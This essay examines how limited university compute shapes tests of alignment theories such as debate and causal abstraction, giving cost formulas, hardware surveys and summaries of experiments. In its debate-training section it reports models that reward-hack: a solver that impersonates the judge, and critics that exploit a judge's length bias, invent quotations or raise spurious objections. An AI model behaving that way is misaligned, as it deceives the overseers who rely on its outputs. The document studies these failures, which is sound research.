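# Compute access and the testing of borrowed academic theory on large AI models by university groups

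## What a test on a large model costs and what universities have

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Some of it uses borrowed theories, which established academic fields developed for their own problems and alignment researchers later applied to AI models. These theories have come from complexity theory, causal inference, neuroscience, algebraic geometry and robust statistics. University groups have often been able to test them only on small models, because most universities lack the computing power ("compute") for tests on large ones. So it is often unclear whether a theory that looks good on a small model would still look good at frontier scale, meaning the size and training compute of the most capable models at a given date.

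In robust statistics, for example, an influence function measures how far an estimate moves when one observation gets slightly more weight, which helps statisticians find outliers that distort a regression line. Alignment researchers applied the calculation to language models, with the trained model in place of the estimate and its training documents in place of the observations. The calculation ranks the documents by how much each one pushed the model towards a particular answer. A student can check the ranking on a toy model overnight by deleting the top documents, retraining, and seeing whether the answer changes. But nobody is going to retrain a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train just to check one ranking.

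"Surviving scale" can mean that researchers can still compute a theory's method on a large model, that its predictions still hold there, or that its results are still useful. A theory can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A group might use several approximations to compute influence scores for a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and not know whether the scores are right. Correct scores could still be useless, for example if they showed that a dangerous answer depended slightly on each of a million documents. Showing that a method runs is easy, since a completed run proves it. Showing that its answer is right usually costs more, because the researcher needs an independent answer to compare it with.

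### What a researcher has to get at

The least demanding tests need only a model's answers. The researcher sends questions and scores the replies, and needs no special hardware if a company sells access to the model.

Other tests need activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. The researcher reads them, or overwrites some of them and observes how the output changes. This requires either an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download, or a job at the company that owns the model. Tests that need gradients need even more compute. A gradient is the direction and rate at which a model's loss (its error on some text) changes as its parameters change, and computing it means running the model forwards and then backwards. Fine-tuning is extra training that uses gradients to change the parameters.

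Tests that repeat the original training are among the most expensive. In a retraining check, researchers change the training data, train the model again and compare the result with a method's prediction. They need to train a model from scratch when the theory concerns the learning process itself and no existing model has the right training data, size or saved history.

Most work on the insides of models falls between the extremes. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe experiments that inspect internal representations, intervene on them, collect gradients, modify parameters, and train small supplementary models alongside the large one. Researchers can do all of this without training a large model, but they need access to its parameters. The developers of the leading commercial models keep those secret, so outside researchers can mostly get only answers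 from these models, whatever their budget. For a retraining check, researchers also need the original data, the training code and preferably some checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saved partway through training. Only a fully open model comes with all of these.

### Two formulas

EleutherAI's *Transformer Math*, a guide from a non-profit research group, contains the two formulas that cover most of the cost.

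One requirement for testing a large model is enough memory to load it. At 16-bit precision, a model takes about 2 bytes per parameter, plus up to 20% overhead. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB, or 17 GB with the overhead, and fits on a good gaming card. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB, or 168 GB with the overhead. The Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that AI companies have bought in large numbers, holds 80 GB, so a group needs three of them to load the 70-billion-parameter model with the overhead. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, needs 810 GB before any overhead, more than a server with eight H100s can hold.

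Updating a model's parameters takes far more memory than loading them. Besides the parameters themselves, at 2 bytes each, the computer must store the gradients, at about 2 bytes per parameter, and the records of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters. With the common AdamW optimizer, those records take 12 bytes per parameter. The total is about 16 bytes per parameter, eight times what loading takes, plus memory for the activations.

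The other formula is for training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes C ≈ 6PD floating-point operations (FLOP), where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each parameter and token, running the model forwards takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, and running it backwards takes about 4. The rule comes from OpenAI's and DeepMind's papers on scaling, and Farhadi and Pratt (2026) were still teaching it at the University of Washington in March 2026.

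Converting FLOP into hours requires a realistic speed, because no training run reaches the speed that a chip's manufacturer advertises. For an H100, a reasonable figure is about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, roughly 40% of its advertised peak. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model is trained on 140 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that produces the best model for a fixed amount of compute. The formula gives 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^11, or 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which takes 1.5 × 10^7 seconds on one H100, or about 4,100 H100-hours (one H100-hour is one hour on one H100). A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as many tokens, needs a hundred times as much compute, so 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens take about 410,000 H100-hours.

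| Access | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, through a company's service | no GPU | no GPU |
| Activations | 17 GB, one GPU | 168 GB, three H100s |
| Gradients for all parameters | 28 GB, one H100 | 280 GB, four H100s |
| Fine-tuning all parameters with AdamW | 112 GB, two H100s | 1,120 GB, fourteen H100s |
| Retraining check on the last 7% of training | about 290 H100-hours | about 29,000 H100-hours |
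| Training from scratch, 20 tokens per parameter | about 4,100 H100-hours | about 410,000 H100-hours |

The memory figures for gradients and fine-tuning leave out activations, which depend on how much text the model processes at once. Fine-tuning needs much less memory if the researcher trains only a small set of added parameters. The training figures are closer to a minimum than an average, since developers often use well over 20 tokens per parameter and EleutherAI advises against training on fewer than 200 billion tokens.

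The compute formula can be checked against measurements in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which timed a few training steps of well-known models on various GPUs and extrapolated to the full run. For a model of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the paper got 32 days on eight H100s, or about 6,100 H100-hours. The formula gives 8,600, so its figure of 4 × 10^14 is a little low for a well-tuned run on a single machine. It would be much too high for a badly tuned one. When the paper compared training times estimated from manufacturers' specifications with those of untuned runs, the estimates were too short by a factor of six.

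### What university groups have

The same researchers asked academics what hardware they could use. In April 2024, 50 people at 35 institutions replied, most of them PhD students reached by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more access could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, 41% could not run a job across more than one machine, and only 10% had access to H100s. One professor at a liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming cards.

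The April 2024 survey had a small, informal sample, and two and a half years is a long time in this field. But Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed some 5,900 accepted papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024 and also found a median of four GPUs, though only about one paper in six reported a GPU count. When they compared a subset of papers with what the first authors told them, 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than their paper reported and 15% had used fewer, so the true median may be somewhat higher. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, still rely on the April 2024 survey for data on academic hardware, which suggests that nobody has done a better one since.

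Researchers' GPUs have improved. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers at three language-processing conferences. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median computing capacity rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the theoretical peak of four A100s (the generation before the H100). Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, only 11.7% used nine or more. The sample includes industry papers, whose hardware is better, so the academic median is presumably lower.

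A fourteenfold increase in hardware speed over five years is far smaller than the growth in training compute for notable AI models. Allen and Taufer put the doubling time of that compute at roughly five months, which gives twelve doublings in five years, or a factor of about 4,000. The comparison is rough, since hardware speed is a rate and training compute is the total work done in a training run. To make up the difference, a university group would have to run its GPUs about 300 times longer.

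University computing capacity is also growing more slowly than industry's. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked at more than 50 leading institutions and estimated that university clusters grow by about 18% a year, against 43% for national laboratories and 78% for industry. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of 2.3 for universities and 18 for industry. The rates are best taken as approximate, because the survey uses a mixture of measured and peak speeds for individual machines. Some campuses are well above the average. Texas A&M was investing $45 million in a system with 760 GPUs of the H100's generation, which together could train the 70-billion-parameter model in the table in a little over three weeks. No single project gets the whole machine, though, because researchers in other fields, such as chemistry and climate science, use it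 too.

Sharing rules matter in other countries as well. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* — 

a 2026 survey of university clusters — puts the number of German universities with a cluster of their own at 55 out of 64. Across all 87 academic clusters in the survey, ten are open only to particular research groups and twelve require a peer-reviewed proposal, while nine need just a simple request. Fourteen are among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and only five of those fourteen consist mainly of GPUs. Money is spreading unevenly in the United States too. According to Allen and Taufer, computing departments at the 90th percentile of research spending went from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, and departments at the 25th percentile barely moved. Public programmes such as the NAIRR pilot, which lends computing time to US researchers,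 exist partly to narrow that gap.

### What groups do with the hardware

Four H100s have a combined 320 GB of memory, enough to load a 70-billion-parameter model and work on its activations. Researchers who study the insides of models might therefore choose models of about that size.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 papers from an existing review of interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, and looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model in each. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing gets 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%. Stronger open models were available for much of that time, so a shortage of good models can't be the whole explanation.

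Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering difficulties hold back research on large models. A model with 530 billion parameters takes about 1 TB of GPU memory just to load, so it has to be split across several machines, and the experimenter's code has to work with the split model. Their solution is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that keeps the large model running for everyone to use.

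The survey doesn't prove that explanation. Some researchers pick a small model because it is easier to understand completely, and they would do so however much hardware they had. Also, the 40% line measures quality and reflects size only indirectly. Small models have improved a lot since 2024, so repeating the count today would probably find fewer papers below the line even if no group had moved to a larger model.

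### Measuring a trend instead

A group that can't test a theory on a very large model can test it on several smaller ones and see how the result changes with size. This requires a model suite, a set of models of different sizes trained in the same way. Without one, a difference between a small model and a large one could come from their training data or other training choices instead of their size.

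The standard example is *Pythia* (2023), a suite from EleutherAI with eight model sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained all the models on the same public data in the same order. It also trained a second copy of the suite on a version of the data with near-duplicates removed. It published 154 checkpoints of each model. A researcher can apply a method at all eight sizes, plot the result against size, and see when in training an effect appears.

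The Pythia team used the suite to test a prediction about memorization. Several members thought language models work iteratively, adding new information and then gradually processing it into a better representation. If so, models should memorize more of the text they saw late in training, since they have had less time to process it. The team checked which training sequences the models could complete word for word and found them spread evenly across training, so the prediction was wrong. Anyone can ask a model to recite text, but the team could tell when the model had seen it only because they knew the order of the training data.

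They also retrained four of the models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint 7% before the end of training, replacing masculine pronouns in the remaining data with feminine ones. Measured gender bias fell at each size, and on one benchmark the largest of the four went from a stereotypical bias to the opposite one. At the speed that Khandelwal and colleagues measured, redoing the last 7% of the 6.9-billion-parameter model's training takes a little over two days on eight H100s, compared with 32 days for the full run. A well-equipped university group can do that, but this method can test only the effects of late changes in the data, not theories about what happens early in training.

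A trend across a suite of models can still mislead. The Pythia team tested whether models do better on facts and numbers that occur more often in their training data. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, a correlation appeared after about 45% of training. It was largely absent in smaller models, so a group with only the smaller half of the suite would have reported no effect. Part of the reason is that models below a billion parameters do so badly at the tasks that there is hardly any performance to correlate with frequency. The same could happen when testing any theory about an ability that small models lack.

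There are other reasons to be cautious about extending a Pythia trend beyond the largest model in the suite. Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the smallest had over 4,000 training tokens per parameter and the largest about 25. A trend with size is therefore partly a trend in how thoroughly each model was trained. Llama 3.1 405B is also 34 times larger than the biggest Pythia model and differs in data and training choices, and eight data points don't constrain a curve very much at that distance. A steady trend is decent evidence about the next model up, but at frontier scale it is a hypothesis that still needs a test.

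### Whether compute is the real limit

Some people dispute that compute is what holds academic research back. The best-known evidence comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, which surveyed US AI researchers in 2022. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 500 complete or partial responses. Of the respondents, 90% rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Academics reported about as many GPU-hours as industry researchers did. CSET concluded that governments should pair any spending on compute with policies to develop talent, and warned that providing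 large-scale compute might widen existing inequalities.

The survey is good evidence about AI researchers in general in 2022, but weaker evidence about tests on large models, because its respondents included many people in robotics and computer vision and answered before the release of ChatGPT. Researchers who already used a lot of compute worried much more about getting enough of it, and academics among them worried most of any group. Gelles and colleagues write that large "foundation models" are an exception to their result. The answers also depend on which projects people attempt. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and someone who does that will truthfully report that compute is not a problem.

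Two studies have examined whether papers that use more computing power receive more citations. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84 to 90% of all reported GPU capability but only 27 to 32% of citations. After adjustment for year, venue and topic, ten times more hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking, and hardware data barely improved predictions of that ranking. Hao and colleagues had earlier found a clearer link between citations and total computing power, though only a modest one with the number of GPUs, and they grant that reputation and networks probably account for some of it. Chen and colleagues' adjusted result deserves more weight on this question. But a paper can collect hundreds of citations for an elegant result on a tiny model, and neither dataset includes the tests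 on large models that were never run because nobody could afford them.

The more useful objection, I think

Testing a large model also takes engineering expertise. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that industry teams at a leading 2021 conference reported hardware five times more powerful than academic teams did. It lists a lack of engineering expertise as a cause of the divide, separate from funding. Running a large cluster is a specialist job, and a PhD student working alone rarely has a specialist to call. Shortages of talent and compute are therefore not entirely separate problems, because the group is often missing someone who could get more out of the GPUs it already has.

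Benchmarks by Khandelwal and colleagues show how much someone who can tune a training setup helps. On the Pythia models, a well-chosen combination of standard efficiency methods made training 4.3 times faster on average than default settings. Nine of the twenty combinations of model and multi-GPU machine ran only after the researchers tuned them. Training one of the models, with a billion parameters, originally took three days on 64 GPUs. The researchers estimate that four A100s could now reproduce it in 18 days.

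For tests on activations or gradients, skill and shared software may well matter more than extra hardware, at least up to about 70 billion parameters. But they can't make up for a lack of hardware when training a model from scratch. Four H100s provide 672 H100-hours in a week, and the 70-billion-parameter run in the table needs about 600 times that, after the tuning.

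## Debate, from complexity theory: tests that need only a model's answers

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI models that have more knowledge than the people who check their work. Two strong models argue over a question in front of a weaker judge, a person or a smaller model, and the judge decides which is right. The idea comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Most tests of debate need only a model's answers.

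### Interactive proofs and the 2018 claim

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. The verifier couldn't solve the problem alone, but with the right series of questions it will catch a prover that makes a false claim. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to train AI models with two competing provers who debate each other. They expected honesty to be the winning strategy because each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. This depends on their central claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

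One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes are below a billion. The judge can't count them all but can test whether a single number is prime. So Alice must also state how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob picks again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether one number is prime, which the judge checks. Alice loses if she gives a false total and Bob is competent, so her best strategy is to give the true one.

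The general result replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm H, where "fast" means polynomial time: its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. If only Alice speaks, she wins when

∃x H(q, x)

or in words, when some statement x convinces the judge. This covers the class NP, problems whose solutions are quick to check. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply y:

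∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially too, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Playing a turn-limited game of Go perfectly is one such problem.

The theorem assumes that the judge applies its rules without error and that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real people and models. One of their worries was that people might keep the beliefs they held before the debate.

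In their own experiment, the judge was a small classifier of handwritten digits that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% without that rule. The debaters were a search algorithm that could test moves on the judge, so the experiment provided little evidence about language models.

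### Two repairs to the theory

In the prime example, Bob has to know which half of the count is wrong, so he may need to do the whole enormous count himself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) addresses this with protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time and a dishonest opponent gains nothing from having exponentially more. The debaters argue about whether a reasoning process that the judge would endorse leads to the stated result.

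The remaining problem is obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can break a claim into many smaller claims and hide an error in one of them, where nobody can find it with reasonable effort. The opponent knows there is an error but can't locate it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a remedy. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes how the prover splits a claim into subclaims and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks the subclaim where it thinks the estimate is furthest off, and the process repeats until a subclaim is simple enough to check. An estimator with accurate probabilities can avoid losing without finding the false subclaim. The guarantee requires that small changes in these probabilities don't overturn the main claim, that the claim can be broken down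 into checkable pieces, and that the estimator plays its best response to the prover.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) criticizes debate for assuming two equally able models, one of them truthful. It offers proofs with a single prover instead of two debaters for certain kinds of computation, such as those whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the answers they get from people or databases are wrong.

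Model size does not appear in any of these theorems. It could affect whether their assumptions hold, since a larger model might argue better for the truth and might also lie better.

### Early tests with hidden texts

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with people at New York University. They recruited 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team. In each debate, two debaters read a science fiction story of about 6,300 tokens and argued over a hard question about it, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal from the story. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

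Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The difference in their scores was larger. A judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who answered 50% without requesting any extra rounds would score −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so once the penalty for extra rounds is included, judges in consultancies did worse on average than if they had answered 50% at the start.

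The same team also tested GPT-4 through OpenAI's API (a service that lets programs send questions to a company's model) and found no benefit from debate, with judges 78% accurate in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, whereas dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues concluded that as experts become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. This is the prediction that matters for scale, but it rested on two skill levels, and the team had started collecting data on the consultancies and GPT-4 months after it started on the human debates.

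In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024), a team led from University College London, also used stories that the judge couldn't see and accessed commercial models through their companies' APIs. Debate between AI models raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which supports the prediction.

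In both studies, though, the judge didn't have the text, so part of the benefit may have come from reading the relevant quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger comparison in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker models as judges and tasks that included mathematics, coding, logic and images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank, and debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering the question alone.

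The comparison with consultancy also overstates the benefit of debate, because a consultant that must defend a wrong answer half the time is a worse adviser than a model that gives its own answer. In the 2018 proposal, neither debater has to defend a wrong answer, and both may give the same answer.

### Tests on stronger models

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues at MIT studied how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between overseer and overseen. They measured the gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players, and compared debate with three other games, including one about hidden backdoors in code. At a given gap, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success, but in all four games that chance fell as the overseen system got stronger, which is evidence against the hope that debate will work better as models improve.

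*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested models from early 2026 on tasks where the judge could see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a second copy (the critic) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. The table shows how often each model could solve the tasks alone and how much the critic added to the judge's score. The score (macro-F1) averages over right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

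| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

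The two small gains are indistinguishable from zero. With a simpler prompt, the first Qwen pairing gained only 7.3 points. That gain is still significant, but the drop shows how much such results depend on wording. In the three pairings where debate helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. In the two pairings without a benefit, neither condition held. By June they had a different explanation. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that adds a set of mathematics problems, they say that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. The two explanations have different implications for more capable models. The gap between critic and human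 judge will widen as models improve, but the judge's own ability won't change, so stronger debaters won't help on any subject where people fall below the necessary level. There are too few pairings to settle which explanation is right, especially as the commercial models were tested only on the puzzles.

Tests with human judges are rarer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), mostly at Argentine and European universities, ran one in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, on topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic, and collected 507 human judgments across five experiments.

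Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it at about 50%. The paper's title slightly overstates how well the humans did. With only two answers to choose from, 57.6% isn't far above guessing, and the percentages would fit a group of just 92 judges, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the data don't support that (p = 1.0). Weighted voting among several judges was more accurate, at 65.3%.

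The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Both knew most of the answers before the debate began, so they were poor stand-ins for an overseer who can't answer the questions alone. Still, debate seems to help some judges of strong models, including human judges, which no one could say in 2023. The benefit varies too much between judges to show a trend with model size.

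### The cost, and what companies contribute

These experiments need little compute. Carro and colleagues generated 200 debates with six turns of at most 100 words each, or at most 120,000 words in total. Their model judges made more than 75,000 decisions. If every decision required reading a 600-word debate, the judges read about 45 million words, or roughly 60 million tokens. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, that would cost $180. Instructions and hidden reasoning would raise the cost, perhaps several times over, but a small grant would cover it. Human judges are the bigger expense. The New York University team spent seven months of 2023 collecting 413 sessions with paid participants.

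Checking the judge's verdict also takes few resources, because the researchers choose questions whose answers they already know. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, and no test can check it directly on those. Researchers can instead use a judge who lacks something they know, by hiding a text or picking an obscure subject, and hope that this resembles judging a question whose answer nobody knows.

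Researchers can ask AI companies to help with API charges. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* offers up to $1,000 in credits for work on responsible deployment, risks and social effects. The credits are valid for 12 months on any of its publicly available models. Applicants need an affiliation with a university or another research organization, and non-profits can apply too. OpenAI reopened the programme in February 2025 and says it particularly wants to support researchers with little money or institutional backing. By the estimate above, $1,000 would cover the API charges for a debate study with a moderately priced model, but not for several repetitions with an expensive one. US researchers can also get API credits through the NAIRR pilot. Elasky and colleagues, who work outside universities, thank the AI company Thinking Machines for their API credits.

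A much bigger programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, is less useful for this purpose. OpenAI launched it in July 2026 and will give 100,000 scientists free access to advanced features, starting with 10,000. It is part of a $250 million initiative to support science, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* page, it is open only to faculty and postdocs who have published in an eligible field, such as computer science or mathematics, in the past three years. Applications open on 23 November 2026. PhD students, who run many of these experiments, don't qualify on their own. The programme also provides the chat product without API credits, which makes it impractical for experiments that need 75,000 judgments.

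OpenAI's credits work only on models that the company currently offers to the public. Once it withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer repeat a test on it or run new debates to compare it with later models. Saved transcripts are a partial remedy. Michael and colleagues published their debates, so a new judge can still read the arguments that the 2023 version of GPT-4 produced, but nobody can prompt that model for a better reply.

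### What answers alone can't show

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. They hoped that a model rewarded for winning debates would learn to be honest and stay honest outside debates. Tests through an API use current models that have never had this training, so they show whether debate between those models helps a judge, but not how the models would behave after thousands of rounds of training to win.

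Commercial models are also hard to use as liars, because their developers have trained them to be truthful. Carro and colleagues had to require each debater to keep to an assigned line of argument, because they feared that both would drift towards the same position in different words. A judge who can spot the lies of a model trained to be truthful might not be able to spot those of a model that is skilled at lying.

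Training a debater requires access to its parameters. At New York University, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained small open-weight debaters by self-play, in which copies of a model debate each other and training favours the arguments that persuade a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that this made judges more accurate, again with stories that the judge couldn't see. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on school mathematics with a weaker judge. The solutions improved, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

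The most capable model in a published experiment of this kind belongs to Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One copy, Alice, solved the problem and another, Bob, criticized the solution. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes that judged the answer correct, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

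Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and her accuracy was falling while her reward rose. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice kept her accuracy. Her best accuracy was 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without Bob, and 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. This is a good but modest result for a method that never sees the true answers, and it comes from a subject where right and wrong are unusually clear.

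Bob's behaviour is less encouraging. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length, so the team had to penalize critiques that exceeded a set limit of 150 words or fewer. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely did. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations. Debate training therefore made the solutions more accurate without making the critic honest, and a test through an API would have shown neither effect. Such a test could even have misled the designers, because Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals after the first critique made no difference in debate without training, whereas in DeepMind's training runs with the weakened judge, a rebuttal from Alice kept the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy.

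Few university groups could repeat this at a similar size. Updating all of Qwen3-30B at 16 bytes per parameter takes 480 GB of memory, which fills six H100s before counting activations. The median academic group has four GPUs. Debate also needs more training than the version without a critic. At DeepMind, only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, and the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players' training stable.

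Guan and Hou, two Harvard students, ran into these limits when they trained prover-estimator debate on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The estimator's probabilities didn't become reliably more accurate, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. They argue that the failure is structural rather than a result of scale, but they also list small models and weak hardware among their limitations. A simpler possible explanation is that the prover had too little training. They updated it only once every five iterations, and the largest model took four days to complete 120 iterations, so its prover was updated only 24 times. That is probably too few updates to tell whether the protocol is flawed or training stopped too early.

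## Causal abstraction, from causal inference: tests that change a model's activations

Two models can reach the same answers in different ways. Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a neural network to follow a particular algorithm. To test it, researchers change a model's activations partway through a computation and see what happens to the answer, so they need a model whose parameters they can load.

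Causal abstraction comes from causal inference, the field that studies how to tell causes from correlations. The field's basic tool is the structural causal model, a set of variables in which each variable has a rule for computing its value from the others. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and recomputes the variables that depend on it. Pushing a barometer's needle down, for example, doesn't make it rain, even though a falling barometer predicts rain.

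A neural network and a short algorithm are both structural causal models. In the network, the activations are the variables and the parameters fix the rules. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matched interventions on the two give matching outputs. Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford applied this idea to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The main theoretical paper, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), also brings several other popular ways of editing activations under the same theory, so a flaw in that theory would affect much other research on models' internals.

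### Swapping one step of a calculation

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues gave a model an amount of money and told it to say "Yes" only if the amount lay between two bounds. One algorithm for this checks whether the amount is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answers "Yes" if both are true.

An interchange intervention uses two prompts, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base prompt but gives one variable the value it had on the source prompt. Here the researcher swaps the lower-bound check:

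| Run | Bounds | Amount | Above lower bound? | Below upper bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $2.50 to $7.50 | $1.50 | no | yes | No |
| Source | $3.50 to $8.50 | $9.50 | yes | no | No |
| Base after the swap | $2.50 to $7.50 | $1.50 | yes (from source) | yes | Yes |

The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by running the source prompt, saving the activation that supposedly holds the lower-bound check, and running the base prompt with that activation in place of its own. If the network now answers "Yes", its output matches the algorithm's. The match is informative because the right answer to both prompts is "No", so the swap can't have worked by carrying over the source's answer.

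Under the strict definition, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), and later in the benchmark *MIB* (2025), every such swap has to match. Real networks rarely manage that, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that do:

IIA = (swaps where network and algorithm give the same answer) / (all swaps tested)

With only two possible answers, an IIA of around 0.5 means very little.

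### Finding the variable inside the network

The main difficulty is knowing which part of the activation to swap, because a network can spread one variable over thousands of neurons, each of which also helps to store other things. In early work, researchers assumed that each variable had its own neurons.

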